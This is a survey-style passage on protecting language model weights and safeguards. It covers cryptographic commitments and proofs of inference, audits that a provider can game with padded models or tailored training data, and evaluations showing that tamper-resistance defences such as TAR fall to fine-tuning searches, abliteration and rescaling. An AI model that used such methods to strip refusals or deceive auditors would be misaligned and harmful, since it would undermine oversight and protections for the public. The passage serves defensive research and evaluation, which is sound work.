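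AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. When it announced the deal, AMD (2026) said it planned to develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors. Any model weights on those processors would be in writable memory, so a combined system would need the same access controls as any other system.

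### Leaving the safeguard out

The main objection to external safeguards is that whoever runs an open-weight model can leave them out. For this reason, Casper and colleagues don't count filters among the technical safeguards specific to open weights, though they think filters are worth releasing with such models. A user can load the weights in a program that never calls the classifier, or run an agent on a machine that has no authorization process. The second condition then fails, even though the classifier's weights may be intact. Encrypted weights on protected hardware might prevent this, but a model released that way would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

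The provider of a hosted model runs both the model and the safeguard, and can correct its own mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no comparable way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

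This reply holds only while the weights stay with the provider, and normal use of the service can leak some of them. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered one layer of two OpenAI production models for less than $20, using detailed probabilities returned with the models' answers. Providers then restricted the features the attack used. One layer is far from a working model, so the attack didn't let anyone escape the provider's filters.

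Someone who steals a hosted model's complete weights can permanently escape the safeguards that run outside them, and the developer may never have prepared those weights for release. Hosted providers therefore still have a reason to use refusal training and filtered data, because only protections in the weights remain in a stolen copy.

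## Committing to weights and proving they were used

The safeguards around a hosted model protect people only if the provider keeps running them and keeps serving the model it tested. A customer cannot check either from outside. The fifth approach addresses whether the provider is still serving the tested model. It does not prevent changes to the weights, but it makes them detectable. The provider publishes a weight commitment, a short value computed from the weights, and later proves that its answers came from those same weights.

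A commitment makes changes to the weights detectable but does not prevent them. A provider can still fine-tune the model or replace it with a cheaper one, and an intruder can still edit the file. The altered weights will no longer match the published value, but someone has to check for the mismatch and act on it.

Without such a proof, customers have little evidence of which model they are using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the tokens on their way to the user. Customers can't reliably tell from the answers which model was used, even when the answers are good.

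### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits. SHA-256, for example, always returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a very different one. Some different files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

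A commitment needs two properties. Binding means that the provider can't find a second set of weights that fits the value it has already published. Hiding means that the value reveals nothing about the weights. A bare hash is binding but doesn't fully hide, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. If a company secretly serves a well-known open-weight model, a bare hash of its weights gives the secret away. The definition that Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use therefore adds a random value ρ:

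com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m is the message, in this case the weights. The provider keeps ρ secret, so nobody else can test a guess.

If the commitment is a single hash of the whole file, checking any part of the model means hashing all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. This value, the root, is the commitment.

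A toy model with four blocks shows how it works. Each block is a single number (12, 7, 25 and 4), and the hash function is

H(a, b) = (17a + 31b + 5) mod 97

where "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The hash of a single block w is H(w, 0). The table shows the tree before and after someone changes the third block from 25 to 26.

| | Original | Third block changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four blocks | 15, 27, 42, 73 | 15, 27, 59, 73 |
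| Hash of the first pair | 30 | 30 |
| Hash of the second pair | 72 | 70 |
| Root | 31 | 66 |

The provider published a root of 31, which the altered model's root doesn't match. The toy function isn't secure, since it has only 97 possible outputs. For example, changing the third block to 122 would leave the root at 31. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, which makes finding such a replacement infeasible.

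The tree also lets the provider prove that one block belongs to the committed model without sending the others. For the third block, the provider sends the block (25), the hash next to it (73) and the hash of the first pair (30). The verifier computes 42, then 72, then 31, and compares the result with the published root. In a tree with a billion blocks, the proof needs only 30 hashes.

A provider that fine-tunes a model with some layers frozen could use a Merkle tree to prove that those layers kept their values. But changes to other weights can still alter the model's behaviour, so the commitment has to cover every weight, including those in any adapter the provider adds for a customer.

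### From a commitment to a proof about an answer

Even a commitment to every weight doesn't show which model answered a particular prompt. A provider could keep the committed file and serve a different model. The client could rerun the prompt, but that takes the weights and expensive processors. Protected hardware can attest to which model ran, though the client then has to trust the manufacturer. A cryptographic proof of inference lets the client check that the committed model produced the answer, without needing the weights or special hardware on the client's side.

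Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, works out a complete version of it. The main steps are these:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture A (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and a commitment to its weights W.
2. The client sends a prompt x and a random number. The random number determines any random choices the model makes among possible tokens, so the provider can't pick the outcome it prefers.
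3. The provider runs the model, gets an answer y and records the intermediate results.
4. It expresses the whole run as equations between these numbers, commits to the intermediate results, and computes a proof π that the equations hold.
5. The client runs a checking program on A, x, y, the commitment and π. The program accepts or rejects.

If the program accepts, then, except with negligible probability, the committed weights produce y when the declared architecture runs on x.

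The client can check billions of multiplications without repeating them because a random test catches nearly every error. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying the weights W by the inputs X gives C. The client picks a random list of numbers r and compares

C r with W (X r)

which takes far less work than computing the full product. If the client draws each number in r at random from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, and does all arithmetic modulo p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Sable's tests draw from about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

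This simple test still requires W. A method called sumcheck removes the need. It treats each table of numbers as values of a polynomial, marked here with a tilde, and tests the product at random points r and s:

C̃(r, s) = Σₖ W̃(r, k) · X̃(k, s)

A short exchange reduces this sum to one value of W̃ and one value of X̃. The provider proves that the value of W̃ is consistent with the weight commitment. The value of X̃ becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, which the verifier tests in the same way, working backwards layer by layer from the answer to the prompt.

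Some operations, such as exponentials, don't reduce to additions and multiplications. For these, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. It must also prove that the numbers stay small enough, because an equation can hold modulo p and still be false for ordinary integers, which a cheating provider could exploit.

In practice, the provider derives each random test from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, instead of exchanging messages with the client at every step. The provider therefore can't steer the tests towards convenient values, and it produces a single file that anyone can check later.

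Even a convincing proof of this kind can leak information about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof uses extra randomness to prevent that, so the verifier learns only that the statement is true. A company with secret weights can generally use a proof system only if it has this property.

Another difficulty is that ordinary language models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding varies with the processor and with which requests run together. One changed token can change the rest of the answer. Solberg therefore converts the model to an integer version with every rounding step fixed in advance, and the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's first choice of next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a test text, and its MMLU score was 81.8% instead of 83.2%. The provider would have to retest the model's refusals, as with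 the rounded weights on Taalas's chip.

### What current systems prove and at what cost

The system that adds the least computation checks only samples. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's internal activations as it answers. The client then picks the layers that matter most for the output and asks for proofs about values in them. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, who doesn't need a GPU. It also resisted attacks designed to avoid detection up to 48% better than the best earlier method, which required the verifier to have a GPU.

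The scheme's low overhead comes with a weaker guarantee. The commitments are cryptographically binding, but the chance of catching a wrong answer is statistical and depends on which parts the client checks. The scheme also relies on a trusted party to generate its public parameters and destroy the secret used to create them. That party also publishes the model, so the method suits open weights.

Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices of tokens and the point where the model stopped. Without proof of the stopping point, a provider could cut answers short to save money. On one graphics processor, Solberg proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with his own software, and about 90 times as long as with a faster standard engine. Across three models, the proofs were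 106 to 477 MiB long, and checking one took 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, and a provider with secret weights would eventually give them away. Before committing, Sable encodes the weights as a list twice as long, from which any half is enough to recover them all. Each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen groups out of 2²² in each column of this list. After T proofs, a client who keeps them all has seen a share of about

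1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. A popular service could answer that many requests very quickly. Anyone who collected the proofs could then run the model without the provider's filters, which would defeat the fourth approach. Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle large proofs.

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, keeps the weights hidden. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes the provider 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 processor proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 21 seconds to check on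 one processor thread. The only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

FlashProve's proofs cover less than Sable's. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof checks only the model's top-ranked next token. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes.

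The software is also a possible weak point. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise the written description, the Lean version and the running program all match. A second, slower verifier written in Lean has agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

Liang's team proves facts about a trained model, not about individual answers. *zkLLMPoT* stands for a zero-knowledge "proof of training", but the system doesn't prove how the training went. That would be very expensive, since one earlier system needed about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Instead, in the method of Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses how to score the model, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor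 choose the test texts. The developer proves the score v that the committed weights θ achieve:

v = L(f(θ, S))

where S is the set of test texts, f is the model and L is the scoring rule. The auditor can choose a rule that measures refusals, or compare the model with an earlier committed version. A provider could therefore prove that a fine-tuned model scores as well on a refusal test as the model it came from, without revealing either set of weights.

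Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of a language model separately. These took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

| System | What a proof shows | Cost to the provider | Cost to the verifier | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorCommitments | Sampled parts of a run are consistent with the published model | 0.97% of inference time | 0.12% of inference time | No |
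| Sable | The integer model produced the whole reply | 41 to 50 times inference, for Qwen2.5-32B | 19 to 56 seconds on one core | No |
| FlashProve | By default, the model's first choice for one next token | 72 to 94 times inference | About 21 seconds on one thread | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed weights achieve a stated score on the auditor's texts | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations | Under half a second | Yes |

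The costs in the table are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different models and hardware.

At these prices, a provider is unlikely to prove every answer, but it may not have to. Gong and colleagues describe audits in which the provider answers normally and later produces proofs for selected requests. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for 1% of its requests, and an auditor picks 300 past requests at random. The chance that at least one of them was answered by the other model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At Solberg's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19 if each covered 4,096 tokens. The audit works only if the provider can't predict which requests will be picked and the auditor treats a missing proof as a failure.

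### Weights that were bad from the start

A commitment fixes whatever weights the provider chose. If those weights already contained a backdoor, or if someone had already removed the model's refusals, every later proof would still be valid.

Gong and colleagues describe an attack in which a dishonest provider advertises a large model but builds it around a much smaller one. Some of the extra layers pass their input on unchanged, and others have large weight matrices of which only a small part affects the result. The provider commits to this padded model and can prove that its answers come from the advertised architecture. When answering, it runs only the small model, which gives the same outputs. Because the weights are secret, a verifier can't use the proofs to tell the padded model from a real large one.

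Gong and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in the cryptography, because the proof correctly shows that the answer is consistent with the committed weights. Customers are mistaken if they also take it as proof of the model's size or of the computation behind the answer. They call for additional protections that tie a correct answer to a verifiable amount of computation. In the meantime, they suggest that testing the model's behaviour, comparing it with reference models, or measuring the provider's running system may expose the most exaggerated claims. Their attack applies to secret weights, so it is less of a concern for models that anyone can inspect.

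Secret weights cause a more technical problem for Sable, whose security argument assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. With larger values, equations could hold modulo p without being true. Anyone can check the range of public weights, but when the weights are secret, the provider computes the commitment and others can't check the range. Solberg suggests a separate range proof, made once for each model, but has not built it.

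### Everything outside the proof

A proof covers one calculation on one input, but a hosted service has many other parts. Most providers put standing instructions in front of the user's message, and these can make a well-behaved model act badly. Sable requires the client to see the whole input, so if the provider has added hidden text, the proof doesn't match the prompt and the client rejects it. But many companies keep their instructions confidential. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove answers from ordinary serving software without revealing hidden prompts or reasoning. Song has produced a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 450 seconds of processor time, but part of the argument that the proofs are zero-knowledge remains open.

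The proof also cannot show that the documents and tool results the provider inserts during a conversation are genuine, only that the model used them correctly.

The proof of the model's calculation also doesn't cover the classifiers that screen prompts and answers, so a provider could switch them off and still produce valid proofs. The provider could in principle commit to the classifiers' weights as well and prove their outputs, but this would require more computation.

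The client also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment. If the provider's server sends it with each answer, the provider can change the model and the commitment together. Solberg therefore relies on a public registry that lists the commitment when the model is released.

### Passing the audit and misbehaving later

One natural use of these tools is to certify a model once and then prove that the same model is still in use. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a secret model. The company commits to the model, an auditor tests it through zero-knowledge proofs, and every customer later receives a proof that their decision came from the certified model, so the company can't switch models after the audit.

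A provider can still cheat if it knows the audit data before it commits to its weights. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider could design its training data so that a model honestly trained on it would pass the audit and fail elsewhere. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the audit data but less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal the manipulation. Similar attacks worked on audits of fairness and of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what a model reveals about the people in its training data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification methods and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. For some of the six, the weakness depends on the audit data being public.

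They propose testing the model on data independent of both the model and its training data, and prove that a model that passes such an audit also has the certified property in deployment, up to a small error. This rules out using public test sets or reusing ones the provider has largely seen, so auditors would have to keep collecting new data. zkLLMPoT follows the same principle by having the auditor reveal the texts only after the developer has committed.

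Even an audit on fresh data can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, an audit with 1,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. A backdoor with an unusual trigger could be even rarer, and if the audit missed it, the commitment would preserve it along with the rest of the model.

### Who can be required to give a proof

This approach suits a provider that is accountable to someone else. The client can reject any answer that lacks a valid proof, and an auditor or regulator can penalise a provider that fails to produce one. Constantin lists several uses for FlashProve. Outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, and people who buy access through a routing service could check that they received the model they paid for. Regulators could check that a company serves only approved models, although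 a proof covers only the answer it accompanies and can't show that the same processors never ran another model.

Anthropic also suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The company describes FlashProve as intermediate progress, and so far it is only a prototype.

Someone who runs a downloaded or stolen copy does not have to prove which weights they used, so a mismatch with the published commitment has no consequences for them. An honest downloader can hash the file and compare it with the commitment to check whether someone altered it in transit, but the commitment does not protect the developer against downloaders.

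## Does trained resistance survive an attacker who searches?

Someone who runs their own copy of a model can ignore commitments and outside filters, so any protection has to come from the weights. Developers report that models trained to resist hostile fine-tuning withstand hundreds or thousands of steps of it. Critics reply that these figures cover only the attacks the developers tried.

The disagreement is about a minimum. Let T(a) be the number of steps that attack a needs to make a defended model harmful while keeping it useful. Here a covers everything the attacker chooses, including the data, the learning rate and the random seed. An attacker who finds the best choice needs only

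min T(a), taken over all attacks a

A developer who tests 20 attacks learns 20 values of T, none of which can be lower than this minimum. A reported step count is therefore an upper limit on how long the defence lasts, and testing more attacks can only lower that limit.

Chance also favours the attacker. If one run of an attack succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n runs is

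1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries. The attacker can share one successful model and discard the other nine.

### Rerunning the defenders' own tests

In 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated, with small changes, the published tests of two defences, representation noising and TAR. Representation noising makes a model's activations on harmful text resemble noise, while TAR simulates attacks during training.

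A re-evaluation of representation noising used the original team's model, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. It changed only the order of the attacker's training examples, which the original code had kept fixed, and ran each attack five times with a different shuffle. The published results fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack.

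They then repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each with new random seeds. The TAR model started at chance level, about 25%, on the biology part of WMDP. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

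Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks on both defences became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the defenders' own training programs with a widely used standard one. One attack on TAR had sometimes failed, but it succeeded every time once the training started more gently.

That last result suggests that TAR worked by making training unstable, a problem engineers have ordinary ways to fix. In the failed attacks, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to damage the model before it could learn anything. With smaller first steps, the loss fell smoothly to near zero.

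The knowledge also seems to have stayed in the weights. If a model has lost information, training it on unrelated data should not bring it back. Yet TAR's score on hazardous biology largely recovered after training on the ordinary biology texts that TAR was designed to preserve. For representation noising, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did better on a comparable test.

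An attacker could defeat an early release of the TAR model without any further training, just by changing the prompt format. The model scored at chance when questions came in the benchmark's usual bare format, but above 45% when they came in Llama's normal chat format. A later release fixed this but was too sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

Qi and colleagues also objected to the way the TAR results were averaged. The version of the paper they examined listed 28 "adversaries", but in biosecurity 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used low-rank adapters, and in Tamirisa and colleagues' own results those two largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 30% and two brought it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%, which looks like a success, but a real attacker would use one of the two stronger attacks.

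These tests used only the kinds of attack that the defenders had said their methods could withstand. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences may still make attacks harder for some attackers. They draw a comparison with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Many defences against these, published at leading conferences, later failed against small variations of known attacks.

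### A systematic search

Two defences may not be representative. TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, applies the same search to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For these five, the team used the defence developers' published weights, so errors in reimplementing the defences can't explain the results.

Hossain and colleagues tested each model against nine attacks. Six trained the model on harmful examples in different ways, two trained it on harmless text, and one disturbed its internal activations without changing the weights. For each combination of model and training attack, an automatic search ran 40 trials with different settings. The activation attack took seven to eight times as much compute per run, so they used one fixed setting for it.

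They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. Of the 40 trials, they considered only those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its starting value, and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

All 21 models, including the five defended ones, exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of attack made little difference, since the six harmful training methods averaged 0.76 to 0.84 across the models. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests.

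The search was also fairly cheap. The longest trials ran for 1,024 steps, so 40 trials took at most about 41,000 steps. Earlier estimates for a model of similar size were $50 to $200 per 10,000 steps, so the whole search would cost roughly $200 to $800, excluding grading. The search didn't find the strongest possible attack. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using more harmful examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70 on a second, stricter grader.

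### Why the attacked model has to stay useful

The condition on ability excludes models like the ruined Qwen3-8B, which would be of little use to an attacker. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores further.

Low ability can also make a model look well defended. After attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the largest 0.84, though the two refused about equally often. The smallest model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

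TAR is the hardest case to judge. It lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than any of the other four published defences. After hostile attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The benefit was larger under Hossain and colleagues' second grader, which gave an average harmfulness of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

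However, TAR had lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking still gave only 24%. The 10% condition compares an attacked model with its own starting point, so an attack on TAR counts as a success even if the resulting model scores very low on MMLU-Pro. The score of about 0.76 shows that an attacker can remove most of TAR's refusals, but not that the resulting model would be as useful to the attacker as an undefended one.

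Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four made almost no difference on the two models with safety training. One of these four was Zhao and colleagues' method, which separates safety neurons from foundation neurons. Hossain and colleagues also ran that method's original code and found no benefit. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attacks. The seventh, their version of TAR, lowered average harmfulness after attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

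The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences for it. One, Booster, limits how much the model can learn from a single step of harmful training. It reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. This attack resembles a customer's dataset with accidental contamination, so trained resistance may be useful in the safety regime. Against the full-strength version of the attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher on every model with the same tuned defences.

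### One setting can reverse the result

A defence can look strong or weak depending on the learning rate the attacker chooses. In 2026, Rosati and colleagues retrained defended models on hazardous biology at different learning rates. They counted the steps until a model passed 60% on the biology part of WMDP, averaged over three runs. The table gives their results for TAR, representation noising and the unlearning method RMU, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Percentages in the third column are final scores for models that did not reach 60%.

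| Model | Score before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Representation noising | 33% | 47% after 510 steps | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 40 | 30 | 23 |

At the lowest of the four learning rates, 510 steps raised TAR's score by less than two points. At ten times that rate, the score reached 64% in about 66 steps. A developer who tested only the lowest rate could truthfully report resistance to more than 500 steps, but an attacker can try all four rates on TAR in about 770 steps.

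The attack at the lowest learning rate may have failed partly because it didn't move the weights far enough. The optimizer in these tests moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so 510 steps at the lowest rate can move the weights about as far as 51 steps at the rate ten times higher. Breaking TAR took 66 steps at that higher rate. A longer run at the lowest rate might have succeeded.

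TAR still did more than the other two methods. At the three higher rates, it needed about three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model. Some of that gap may exist because the undefended model started at 48% and had less to learn. Even if the defence caused the whole gap, it added only a few dozen steps to the attack.

### Attacks that involve no training

Kuo and colleagues tested defended models against two known attacks that don't require fine-tuning. One, often called abliteration, is the edit to the refusal direction that Wang and colleagues had found to defeat SEAM. The other makes the model continue from the opening of a compliant answer. Abliteration was usually the stronger of the two, and the table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after it.

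| Test set | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM failed almost completely because it only acts against harmful training. The knowledge behind harmful answers was still in the weights, and only the refusals prevented the model from giving them. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR held up better because its simulated attacks suppress harmful behaviour more strongly. In their tests, the internal activations for harmful and harmless requests were further apart in TAR models.

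These figures somewhat favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When they chose one version in advance, using other questions, the success rate on BeaverTails was still 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR.

TAR's performance is less certain than the table suggests. Kuo and colleagues report a 33% success rate for the full search on HarmBench in their main results, but they also report 77% for the same search. In another experiment, with a different model judging the answers, abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests. TAR also lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 47% in that experiment, while SEAM lowered it to 63%.

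Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning. Like TAR, it trains the model against a simulated attack, in this case abliteration. The program abliterates a copy of the model, measures how easily the copy produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to make this harder. On a small Gemma model with no other defence, this reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 11%.

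The remedy did nothing against fine-tuning when used alone on Llama. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 83% to 67% and of a fine-tuning attack from 50% to 43%. Each addition protects against an attack the developer already knows about, but the attacker can look for a different one.

### Assuming that the safeguard will fail

A developer who can't rely on trained resistance can still estimate how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

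They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Further training that rewarded compliance easily brought the refusal rate close to 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to perform well in biology, where it used a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on hacking competitions in a programming environment.

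The results were reassuring for the time because the modified gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model.

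According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and agreed that the model had not reached High capability in either field. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

A developer can use this method to judge whether release would be acceptable if every safeguard failed, but it doesn't make the model any safer. It can only support release while the model's abilities are limited. It can also underestimate the danger if attackers later find better training methods, and by then nobody can recall the weights.

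Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, can build complete software exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Zhipu AI. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but Claude runs on servers that its provider controls, so the comparison doesn't test safeguards in the weights alone.

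### Modified models in circulation

Most users never need to carry out such an attack, because someone else has already published the resulting model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, reported in November that many were still there.

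Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a safeguard doesn't necessarily break those rules, because the person who removed it may have had another purpose. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Another modified version by the same creator, who claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, remained available.

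The number of tagged models doesn't measure harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but worried about making the finished models available to everyone.

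Sharing also weakens defences that work by making attacks more expensive. A safeguard that raised the cost of an attack from $100 to $10,000 would deter many people. But if one person paid and uploaded the resulting model, everyone else could download it for free. The higher cost protects the public only if it deters everyone who would publish the model, or if platforms remove the copies quickly.

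### What would vindicate the defenders

A convincing result would have to come from a team that didn't design the defence but knew how it worked and could tailor attacks to it. The team would search over data, learning rates and random seeds, use both full fine-tuning and adapters, and try edits that need no training. It would report the most successful attack instead of the average.

None of the defences in these tests comes close to success. On TamperBench, a successful defence of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would keep the MMLU-Pro score near the undefended 45% and the worst harmfulness score close to its level before the attacks. In Rosati and colleagues' test, attacks would have to need many steps at every learning rate. To make tampering pointless, even the easiest successful attack would have to take about as many resources as training a comparable model without the safeguard.

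Defenders could also make a more modest claim, such as that a method protects against accidental contamination or multiplies the effort an attack requires by a stated factor. The results for Booster and TAR give some support to such claims. But even a very thorough search can miss an attack, so tests alone can't establish the minimum effort an attacker needs. That would take a mathematical argument that covers untried attacks.

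## Can slow learning be guaranteed against someone who holds the weights?

In the same 2026 work that compared defences at several learning rates, Rosati and colleagues looked for a mathematical guarantee that a released model would be slow to retrain. Their method, SpecDef, makes the loss so steep in some directions that ordinary training breaks down. They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, using resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model.

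### Curvature and step size

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots the minimum and can increase the loss.

L now stands for the largest curvature in any direction, not for the loss. The standard learning rate is 1/L. At rates between 1/L and 2/L, gradient descent overshoots and oscillates. Above 2/L it can diverge, meaning the error grows with every step.

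A loss with two weights, u and v, shows how much time this can cost:

½Lu² + ½v²

The curvature is L along u and 1 along v. One step at learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − ηL and v by 1 − η. If η is 1/L, u reaches zero immediately, but v shrinks only by a factor of 1 − 1/L. Cutting the error in v to 1% of its starting value takes

t = ln 100 / −ln(1 − 1/L)

steps, which is about 44 when L = 10 and about 46,000 when L = 10,000. Longer steps don't help. With L = 10,000, a learning rate of 0.1, which was fine when L was 10, multiplies u by −999 at every step.

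### Rescaling without changing the outputs

The steepness along u depends partly on how the network stores the weight. Suppose the file contains u′ = 31.6u instead of u, and the network divides by 31.6 wherever it uses the weight. Every output stays the same, but the loss in terms of the stored numbers is now about

½ · 10 · u′² + ½v²

and 44 steps are enough again. With a factor of 100 instead of 31.6, both curvatures would be 1 and training would finish in a single step. This is function-preserving rescaling, and it costs one multiplication per affected weight.

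Language models have many places where weights can be rescaled without changing the model's output. An attention head, for example, multiplies queries, computed with one weight matrix, by keys, computed with another. If one matrix is multiplied by a factor α and the other is divided by α, the products don't change. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows that plain gradient descent on the rescaled weights is equivalent to training the original weights with two different learning rates, η/α² for the matrix that grew and ηα² for the one that shrank.

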